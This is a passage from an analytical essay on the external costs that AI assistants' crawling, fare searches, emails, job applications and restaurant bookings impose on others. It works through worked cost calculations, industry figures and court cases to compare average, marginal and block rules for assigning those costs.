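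Wildani and Ahmad, in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, found this effect at Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites. On one of its servers, AI crawlers caused a clear but limited drop in the share of requests answered from stored copies. *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the research behind that post, attributes the problem to large volumes of varied requests with very little reuse. In a model of an assistant that searches repeatedly to refine an answer, typically 70 to 100 percent of the pages fetched in each round were new. Initial experiments suggest that a different rule for discarding copies could protect human readers completely, so the external cost of a crawl depends partly on the site's own software.

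### Bots' share of Wikimedia's traffic

Mueller and colleagues reported that bots make about 35 percent of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65 percent of its most resource-intensive traffic, the requests that reach the main data centres. Crawlers request all pages, not just the popular ones that people tend to read.

These two percentages allow a rough comparison. If there are V page views and E expensive requests, a bot view has a 0.65E/(0.35V) chance of being expensive, and a human view has a 0.35E/(0.65V) chance. The ratio is (0.65/0.35)², or about 3.5. The true figure could be higher, since 65 percent is a minimum. But the calculation treats all expensive traffic as page views, and bots also reach Wikimedia's servers in other ways.

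A flat average per view hides this difference. It assigns each bot view 54 percent of the expensive traffic that bot views cause on average, and each human view 1.86 times the human average. Bot and human views differ less in total cost than in expensive requests, because hits also cost something. If a tenth of all views were misses, and each miss cost 20 units and each hit 1 unit, an average bot view would cost 4.5 units and an average human view 2.0.

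Separate averages for bots and people would still be misleading for an assistant, because the cost of a request depends on whether the page is in the cache. An assistant that fetches one popular article to answer its user's question will probably get a stored copy, just as a person would.

Newer figures don't update this comparison. Wikimedia's software website, MediaWiki, still gave the same two percentages in March 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 mentions "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" but gives no new split. On Cloudflare's network, Wildani and Ahmad put automated traffic at 32 percent of all traffic in April 2026, while the trade publication PPC Land reports that bots made up 57.4 percent of traffic to web pages in early June. The two figures count different kinds of traffic, so they don't show a trend, and neither measures cost.

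### The hour when the connections filled up

The timing of a fetch matters too. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled easily. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, doubling Wikimedia's normal network traffic. A few of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

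Mueller and colleagues say the network should have handled the surge. But traffic from images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of automated downloads, which left less spare capacity. Suppose removing either the extra downloads or the video viewers would have kept the connections clear. The marginal rule then assigns the whole delay to each group, and the Shapley value assigns half to each if each group counts as one player. A scraper that downloaded an image over those connections during that hour added to other people's delay, but the same download on a quiet night may have delayed nobody.

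Part of the load may also depend on which files Wikimedia offers in bulk. HaeB, a Wikipedia editor, pointed out in a comment on the article that Wikimedia had not published a bulk copy of its media files for more than a decade, so anyone who wanted all of them had to fetch them one by one. Mueller replied that scrapers also fetch text that is available in bulk, probably because companies prefer tools that work on every website.

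### Why fares are hard to store

A news article rarely changes, so a site can send the same copy to thousands of readers. A fare depends on the route, dates, length of stay, fare class and sometimes the traveller, and it changes as seats sell. Burke, who works for the flight-data company OAG, explains in *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture* that a stored fare starts to go out of date immediately, and that a personalised one is useless to anybody else. A search for the cheapest day in a month can require about 450 calls to an airline's systems.

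Live searches are closer to the proportional curve than page views are, because each search needs its own calculation. At busy times, searches also delay one another.

Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* describes an extreme case that came to light in June 2026. Kiruba Shankar, the founder of an insurance technology company, wanted one airline ticket and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search Etihad Airways' website. The agent collected 881,076 fare options, covering every date in a month-long range and every stopover on four routes. Shankar told Skift he was "just a user who outsourced a job to AI".

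One reply can list many fares, so the number of options can be much larger than the number of searches. The agent would have made about 8,800 searches if replies averaged 100 options each, or about 88,000 if they averaged 10. The load on Etihad's servers could differ tenfold between the two cases.

Long searches also have diminishing returns. If an agent examines fares in random order, the chance that the nth is the cheapest so far is 1 in n. After 10,000 fares, the next one has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an improvement, but retrieving it takes as much computing as retrieving the first. People stop looking when they get bored, but an assistant needs some other reason to stop, such as an estimate of what another search costs the airline.

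### Searches per booking

In the travel industry, the look-to-book ratio is the number of searches per ticket sold. Burke estimates that it was 100 to 200 in the early years of online booking and had reached 10,000 to 20,000 by mid-2026. Much of this growth came before AI agents. For example, one query on a price-comparison site can set off searches at many airlines and travel agencies. Burke expects agents to push the ratio as high as 200,000, possibly in 2026, and considers 2 million plausible by 2030.

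These are rough estimates, and Burke warns readers not to take them literally. They combine figures from Sebastien Gibergues, a former vice-president of the travel technology company Amadeus, with similar ones from its competitor Sabre. OAG says they also fit its experience. OAG and Sabre sell products meant to address the problem, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to it.

The ratio is an average over everyone who searches, including people who never buy a ticket. It doesn't show how many searches one booking needs or what each search costs. At a tenth of a cent per search, 20,000 searches would cost $20 and 200,000 would cost $200. OAG's chief executive, Filip Filipov, told PhocusWire, a travel technology news site, that the industry should avoid situations like spending $200 on searches to sell a $100 ticket. In a theoretical model reported in Skift's newsletter, agents'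 searches cost $35 to $65 per booking, compared with a commission of $25 to $30.

If an airline's ticket sales cover the cost of the searches that led to them, it can treat those searches as an ordinary business expense, like the paperwork for Zocdoc's new patients, rather than an external cost. The airline gets nothing in return for a search by someone who was never likely to book.

### Counting computing instead of searches

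In October 2025 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, proposed new ways to measure the problem. IATA's *Look-to-Book* (2025) introduces a white paper that it produced with 14 airlines, 11 technology providers and 8 sellers. The proposed measures include CPU-to-Order, the total computing effort per booking, and Offer-to-Order, the number of full offers that airlines generate per booking. Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches* reports IATA's view that such measures are now more relevant than the look-to-book ratio.

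The difference matters most when some searches need much less computing than others. Burke recommends that airlines answer early questions, such as whether July is cheaper than June, with approximate prices calculated in advance. Many travellers can share the same stored estimate, even if it is several hours old. The airline would calculate an exact fare only when somebody seems ready to book.

Burke compares 20,000 live searches with 200,000 searches, 99 percent of which use stored estimates. Suppose a live search takes 1 unit of computing and a stored estimate takes 0.01.

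| Measure, per booking | All searches live | 99 percent use stored estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Full offers | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Units of computing | 20,000 | 3,980 |

The number of searches rises tenfold while the computing falls by 80 percent. With these numbers of searches, stored estimates save computing as long as each uses less than an eleventh of the computing of a live search. The airline must also keep the estimates up to date, but this is a fixed cost, so one more search doesn't change it.

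In the second case, the average search takes about 0.02 units. A charge based on that average would be twice the marginal cost of looking up an estimate and a fiftieth of the marginal cost of a live search. An assistant paying that charge would have little reason to use estimates first and check only a few promising fares live.

Other companies are trying to make exact fares cheaper to serve. Sabre's system predicts whether a stored fare is still valid and uses that prediction to determine whether to query the airline. Sabre says 95 percent of its stored results match live offers and the system has cut look-to-book ratios by up to 28 percent. Burke, whose company favours a different approach, believes neither this system nor a similar one from Amadeus covers airlines' own websites, where Shankar's agent was searching.

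### Two court decisions about small loads

American courts considered small loads on other people's servers long before AI assistants existed. In 1999, Bidder's Edge ran a site that let shoppers search many auction sites at once. To build its database, it sent eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day, and continued after eBay told it to stop. eBay estimated that these requests made up between 1.11 and 1.53 percent of the load on its listing servers.

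eBay claimed between $45,323 and $61,804 in damages for ten months, which works out at less than a quarter of a cent per request at that volume. It calculated this by assigning Bidder's Edge a proportional share of its costs, as under the average rule. The federal judge, Whyte (2000), in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc*, found no support for that measure. Californian law awarded only the actual harm, and eBay had not identified any extra expense or disruption that the crawler caused. On this point the decision follows the marginal rule.

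Whyte nevertheless ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling while the case continued, mainly because he thought other companies would otherwise copy it and together they could slow or crash the site. This reasoning resembles the block cost, since it considers many similar crawlers together. One of eBay's experts asked what would happen if 30 or 40 companies did the same. At 1.53 percent each, 40 more crawlers would add about 61 percent to eBay's load.

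The prediction that others would follow was reasonable, because Bidder's Edge had resumed listing eBay's auctions after learning that competitors were doing so. But another expert's claim that "only a few more" crawlers would overwhelm eBay would be true only if the servers were already near capacity.

Whyte also wrote that even a small use deprived eBay of part of its own capacity, and that the law gives nobody a right to such use. Read alone, this would make any unauthorised request a legal wrong, however little capacity it used.

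The Supreme Court of California rejected that reading three years later in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to up to 35,000 employee addresses over 21 months. Intel sued for trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property). A majority ruled for Hamidi because Intel had shown neither actual nor threatened harm to its computers. There was no evidence that the emails had slowed the system or imposed "any marginal cost" on running it.

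This is close to the marginal rule, but it counts only injury to the computers. The court held that the time Intel's staff spent trying to block the emails and the time its employees spent reading them were not such injuries, although both would be part of an email's external cost.

The majority read Whyte's eBay decision as resting on the harm that widespread copying would do. It didn't reject that argument, but noted that Intel had not shown that others were likely to copy Hamidi. It described two other cases that differed on the same point. In one, a domain name registrar could not measure the burden of a competitor's automated searches, but won an order against them because others would probably do the same. In the other, Ticketmaster lost its trespass claim against a company that used little of its capacity, and the court saw no sign of "dozens or more parasites" joining in.

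Under both decisions, therefore, a small share of the load is not enough by itself. They differ mainly in whether the court expected many others to act the same way. The standard of proof also differed, because Whyte's order was temporary and needed only a possibility of irreparable harm, whereas Intel had won a permanent ban without a trial, which required undisputed evidence of an injury.

Before the lawsuit, eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a shopper asked for something, much as an AI assistant does. This would have reduced the load as long as shoppers' queries needed fewer than 100,000 requests a day. With enough shoppers, one shared database would cause less load than a separate search for each shopper.

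### Fees, limits and prices that follow the load

Website owners have begun to charge for automated visits. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system in which a site responds to a crawler's request with a price, and the crawler can pay or leave. A crawler can also state its maximum price in advance. At first, each owner could set only one price for the whole site.

If the owner sets that price to recover the cost of the servers, it follows the average rule. If a cache hit costs 1 unit, a miss costs 20 and a tenth of requests miss, the fee would be 2.9 units. An assistant would then skip a cached page worth 2 units to its user, although sending it costs the site only 1. It would fetch an uncached page worth 10 units, although that costs the site 20. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) reports that Cloudflare added custom prices in December 2025. These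 could reduce both errors if owners charged more for pages that are rarely in the cache.

Owners may also set prices for reasons other than server load, however. Many publishers want to be paid for their writing. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in July that Cloudflare would start paying publishers according to how often AI services use their work instead of how often they crawl it. An AI company can crawl an article once and use it a thousand times, so use is probably a better measure of the article's value. But a company that fetches a page a hundred times and uses it once would pay no more than one that fetches and uses it once, so the fee would give it no reason to reduce the load.

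Rate limits cap the number of requests from each client. In *New global API rate limits*, Tweed (2026) announced that Wikimedia would set low limits for anonymous programs and higher ones for programs that identify themselves. At the time, about a third of requests to its programming interfaces were unidentified. Bots that Wikipedia's volunteers have approved are exempt.

A rate limit works like a price of zero up to a set number of requests and an infinite price after that. It resembles the block approach because it restrains a client's requests as a group without pricing each one. But a fixed limit doesn't adjust for other clients' traffic, so it can reject a harmless request when the server is quiet and still let a thousand clients within their limits overload it together. Clients can also evade limits by spreading requests across many addresses, as the digital rights group EFF warns.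 Bidder's Edge did this after eBay blocked 169 addresses.

A charge that rises with the load would follow the marginal rule. In the single-server queue described earlier, a request delays other people 45 times as much at 90 arrivals a second as at 50, so the charge for delay should be 45 times as high. In its 2025 announcement, Cloudflare raised the possibility of prices that vary with demand but left open how to set them. Wildani and Ahmad suggest a version without money, in which sites postpone bulk crawls while their servers are busy. Waiting is usually acceptable for companies collecting training data, but not for a user who has just asked an assistant a question.

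Charges of this kind would bring in little money from a server with plenty of spare capacity, though its owner still has to pay for it. Wikimedia covers much of this cost with donations, along with fees from a separate paid service. According to heise online's *Wikipedia becomes fee-based for AI bots*, occasional use of that service is free and heavy users pay.

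## One email, application or booking: using up attention and places

A crawl or a fare search mostly uses machines, and their owner can buy more. An email uses a reader's time, and a booking uses a place that nobody else can then have. Readers' time and places are hard to increase, so the cost to other people depends mainly on how many others want the same hour or table.

### Two averages for one spam message

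The best-known estimate of what email costs other people concerns spam, and it predates AI assistants. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Other people lost around $100 for every dollar of revenue. In a working paper of the same name, Reiley and Rao (2012) estimated that this ratio was three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution.

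The economist Joshua Gans works through the cost of spam in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*. Rao and Reiley assumed that a person takes five seconds to deal with a spam message and that an hour of their time is worth $25, which makes about 3.5 cents a message. The time users spent on spam was worth $14 billion a year, and anti-spam technology cost $6.5 billion. Dividing $14 billion by 3.5 cents gives about 400 billion messages a year in American inboxes. Rao and Reiley also thought that users would receive 100 times as much spam without filters, which implies that spammers sent them roughly 40 trillion messages a year.

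The same $20 billion is therefore 0.05 cents per message sent, or 5 cents per message that reached an inbox. The lower average suits a message that a spammer has just sent, because filters will stop 99 in 100, and the higher one suits a message that has already got through. The marginal cost is lower, at 0.035 cents for a message just sent and 3.5 cents for one in an inbox, because one message fewer would hardly change spending on filters.

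Gans thinks one second per message is more realistic than five. At one second, users' time would cost $2.8 billion, and the average cost per message in an inbox would fall to 2.3 cents.

None of these figures applies to an email the recipient wants. Suppose an assistant asks a letting agent whether a flat is still free. Filters will probably let the email through, and the agent may spend three minutes on it. At $25 an hour, that is $1.25 of the agent's time, or 25 times the average for spam in an inbox. But the agent advertised the flat to attract such enquiries, so the time is an ordinary business expense. If the assistant instead writes to 40 agents for a user who will rent one flat, the agents spend two hours in total, and most of them gain nothing.

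### Reading time, crowding and weaker signals

One more message takes time to read, may draw attention away from other messages, and can make readers trust every similar message a little less. These effects change in different ways as the number of messages grows.

Reading time follows the proportional curve. If each enquiry takes the letting agent three minutes, the hundredth takes as long as the first.

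An extra enquiry affects other senders only when the agent is busy. If the agent answers everything in order, each enquiry delays the ones behind it, and the delay rises steeply near capacity, as in the single-server queue. If the agent has only an hour a day, some enquiries get no answer. Suppose the agent can answer 20 and picks them at random. With n other enquiries, where n is at least 20, an extra one has a 20/(n + 1) chance of an answer, and if it gets one, somebody else doesn't. Other people lose an average of 0.95 answers when there are 20 other enquiries, 0.49 when there are 40 and 0.2 when there are 100. The loss falls because an extra enquiry in a very full inbox will probably go unanswered.

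Once the hour is full, an extra enquiry doesn't add to the time the agent spends. Counting three minutes of reading as well as the answers that other people lose would count the same loss twice.

The strength of a signal depends on the mix of messages, not their number. Suppose 50 suitable freelancers write polished proposals, and employers would pay $100 more for someone they knew to be suitable. AI then writes equally polished proposals for unsuitable freelancers. Employers can't tell the two groups apart, so the extra they will pay is $100 times the share of polished proposals that come from suitable freelancers.

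| AI-written proposals so far | Extra pay for a polished proposal | Total loss to the 50 from one more | Average loss per AI-written proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $98 | – |
| 50 | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| 150 | $25 | $6 | $25 |

At 50 AI-written proposals, one more cuts the pay of each of the 50 suitable freelancers by only about 50 cents, for a total loss of about $25. That total would stay about the same if the number of both kinds of proposal doubled. The early AI-written proposals cause most of the loss, so an assistant that sends one when the signal is already weak does much less harm than the average AI-written proposal.

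Employers still pay out $5,000 extra in total, so the unsuitable freelancers gain what the suitable ones lose. The net loss comes from employers hiring people who do the work badly.

### Evidence from a freelance market

Two large studies measured this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job details. They gave no credit for tailoring to a proposal that nearly copied an earlier one by the same freelancer.

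Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for being tailored to the job raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. High scores also predicted that the freelancer would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored proposals, and the scores no longer predicted completion.

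In the same data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards, but employers filled almost the same share of jobs. Each application's chance of success fell by 55 percent. An extra application therefore did little to create work and mostly affected who got it.

Other things changed over those years too, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed the written signal from it. Freelancers in the top fifth by ability won work 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. The total benefit to both sides fell by only 1 percent, partly because nobody spent time writing proposals and the less able freelancers who won the work tended to have lower costs.

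*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines a button that Freelancer.com gave some subscribers in April 2023, which writes a cover letter for a particular job. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues analysed more than 5 million letters from the eight months around the launch, comparing freelancers who had access with those who didn't. Freelancers used the button for about 17 percent of letters, and those who had previously tailored their letters least benefited most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52 percent.

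That correlation also weakened for letters freelancers wrote without the button, which is consistent with an external cost. However, freelancers may have written some of those letters with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Employers gave more weight to freelancers' past work on the site, which favours established freelancers over newcomers.

Access to the button raised a freelancer's chance of a callback by about 5 percent, though that estimate is fragile. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of callbacks or hires, so other applicants probably lost any callbacks these freelancers gained.

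AI can also make a signal clearer. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright ran experiments in hiring and start-up investing. When applicants had access to ChatGPT, evaluators' accuracy fell by 4 to 9 percent overall, but it rose for applicants from countries where English is not the main language. Awkward English may have hidden some of those applicants' ability, so an assistant that helps a capable person write clearly could benefit the employer too.

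### When employers rely on experience

Employers who learn little from a letter can still interview people, but interviews take time. Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy modelled the consequences in *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (2026). According to a Chinese summary by 冷眸, *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (2026), the firm in their model sees each applicant's experience and an imperfect application. As applications become less informative, the firm rationally relies more on experience. Suitable applicants without experience lose most, because a good application was their only way to stand out.

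The firm also evaluates too few people, because it ignores what a job is worth to the applicant. Suppose a full evaluation costs $100, and a good match is worth $1,000 each to the firm and the applicant. The firm will evaluate only people with at least a 10 percent chance of being suitable, although a 5 percent chance is enough to make an evaluation worthwhile for the two together. If weaker signals reduce a newcomer's apparent chance from 12 to 8 percent, the firm stops considering that person.

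A cheap test, such as a short work sample, can solve this problem. Suppose 80 percent of suitable newcomers would pass it, compared with 20 percent of the others. A pass then raises the chance that a newcomer is suitable from 8 to 26 percent, enough to justify the full evaluation. The firm gains if the test costs less than about $39 per person, provided that applicants can't have their AI assistants complete it. The model shows how newcomers can lose out, but it includes no estimate of how many do.

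In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) consider applicants who differ in how easily they can improve their applications. As those differences grow, the best hiring rule for society comes close to using credentials and work history alone. In one of their examples, an employer who requires written material hires the same people as one who doesn't, but the successful applicants spend almost as much on it as the job is worth to them. The employer can end this spending by no longer asking for the material, but an assistant can't end it by writing a plainer letter for its own user.

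### A limit of five papers

Organisers can also limit how much each person sends. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions for its 2027 edition. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

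Suppose the reviewers' total time is fixed and is enough for 20 hours on each of 800 papers. With 1,665 papers, each gets 9.6 hours, and one more paper takes about 9.6 hours from the others combined. That is less than the roughly 20 hours an extra paper would take if there were 800, but it comes from reviews that are already about half as long.

A limit per author doesn't cap the total. As few as 333 authors, each working alone, could have submitted all 1,665 papers. The limit gives an author with eight papers a reason to drop the three weakest, but it doesn't discourage anyone from submitting a single weak paper. The two totals also can't show how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

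Counting papers ignores their length as well. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines reviewers' load as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each takes. A patent application with fifty claims and a 120-page specification takes an examiner much longer than one with three claims and ten pages, but a simple quota counts each as one application. Naito proposes a score based on features that anyone can count and a cap on the total load. Patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

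Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the load keeps growing. By Naito's formula, when the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. In 2026, the preprint repository arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a limit that slows growth only if the number of submitters doesn't rise to match.

Freelancer.com sells larger application quotas. During Cui and colleagues' study, free members could apply for 6 jobs a month, while members who paid $8.95 a month got 100 applications and the letter-writing button. One more application within the allowance carried no extra charge, as with a request within a website's rate limit.

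### One of twenty tables

Reviewers can spread their time more thinly, but a restaurant table seats only one party at a time. Suppose a restaurant has 20 tables for the evening and each party wants one. If 20 or fewer parties want to come, nobody loses anything. Suppose that any party left without a table follows its next-best plan, which it values at £20 less. If n parties want to come and n is above 20, the total cost is £20 × (n − 20).

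With 25 parties, the marginal cost of a booking is £20, because without it one more of the other parties could have a table. The average cost and the Shapley value are both £100/25, or £4. Every booking past the threshold displaces somebody here, whereas at the clinic a booking well past the threshold added nothing to callers' costs.

The £20 may depend on other restaurants. A displaced party that gets a table at a similar restaurant loses little. If the second restaurant is full too, the party may displace someone there, and the loss falls on whoever ends up without a good alternative.

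An assistant rarely knows how many other parties will want a table. Its booking displaces one of them if there are at least 20, so the expected marginal cost is £20 times the probability of there being that many. The tabulated figures assume that the other parties decide independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution.

| Average number of other parties | Chance of 20 or more | Expected marginal cost | Expected average share |
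|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | £0.07 | under £0.01 |
| 15 | 12% | £2.50 | £0.28 |
| 20 | 53% | £10.59 | £1.78 |
| 25 | 87% | £17.33 | £4.30 |

The average rule gives a much lower figure in every row because it divides the loss of a few displaced parties among everyone who wanted a table. If the table is worth £10 to the user, the average rule always permits the booking. The marginal rule permits it when the assistant expects 10 or 15 other parties, but not when it expects 20 or 25. If the table is worth £25 to the user, both rules permit the booking on any evening, because the user gains more than a displaced party would lose.

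### Holding three tables and cancelling two

Suppose the assistant books three of the 20 tables while its user chooses a time, then cancels two too late for anyone else to use them. Those two tables stay empty and benefit nobody. The spare bookings displace one party if exactly 18 other parties want a table, and two if 19 or more do.

The expected cost of the two spare bookings is £0.43 when the assistant expects 10 other parties, £8.63 for 15, £26.43 for 20 and £36.95 for 25. With 20 other parties, the spare bookings cost other diners two and a half times as much as the table the user keeps. The restaurant also loses its profit on any table it could have filled. If having a choice of times is worth £5 to the user, the spare bookings are justified only on the evening with 10 other parties.

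Cancelling early reduces the expected cost. If each cancelled table has an 80 percent chance of going to a displaced party, the expected cost with 20 other parties falls from £26.43 to £5.29.

Spare bookings can also cause a shortage even when there are enough tables for everyone. Suppose 20 parties want the 20 tables, and each party's assistant takes three if it can. Six assistants take 18 tables, the seventh takes the last two, and 13 parties find the restaurant full. If the seven cancel their 13 spare tables too late, the 13 parties without tables lose £260 in total.

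One assistant can prevent little of this alone. If the first assistant booked only one table, later assistants would take the two it left, one of them as a spare, so only one more party would eat there. The marginal cost of its two spares is therefore £20, or £10 each. If all seven assistants gave up their spares, all 20 parties would get a table, and the block cost would be £20 per spare. Each assistant also has a reason to hold spares, because if it waits for its user to choose a single time, it may find nothing left.

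### What restaurants report

The evidence that assistants make such bookings is still anecdotal. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes trying to book a San Francisco restaurant the moment it released its tables, when a month of reservations disappeared in about 90 seconds. Barmann doubts that people made all of these bookings by hand, but the speed alone can't show how many were duplicates.

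Barmann also reports that Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of New York's Golden Steer, complains that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and contain the most errors. One example is a table booked for five that turns out to be for two, which keeps three seats from other diners.

British restaurants began reporting problems with automated requests around the time Meta launched its assistant Muse there (Business Quarter, *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations*, 2026). The booking platform Resy has banned bots altogether (Faisal, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, 2026). In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book sought-after tables, but *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) questions whether the newer AI apps are legal.

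OpenTable, a booking company with a commercial interest in the matter, gives a more favourable picture. PYMNTS's *OpenTable Reports Diners Reached Through AI Tools Spend 20% More* (2026) says that OpenTable's links with AI tools brought restaurants 17 times as many seated diners as a year earlier. But that figure leaves out tables that an assistant booked and then cancelled, so OpenTable and Signorelli could both be right.

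Assistants may also reduce the number of empty tables. Some watch booking sites around the clock and book any table that becomes free, so a table may still be used after a late cancellation. But people without an assistant are at a disadvantage in getting these tables.

A ban on bots blocks an assistant that books one table for a user who will turn up, as well as one that holds three. A cancellation fee charges only for the unused tables. In the example, a fee equal to the expected loss to other diners would be about £13 per spare table when the assistant expects 20 other parties, and 21p when it expects 10. However, collecting the fee can take up staff time. Barmann reports that some diners send lawyerly emails, several pages long, demanding their cancellation fees back.
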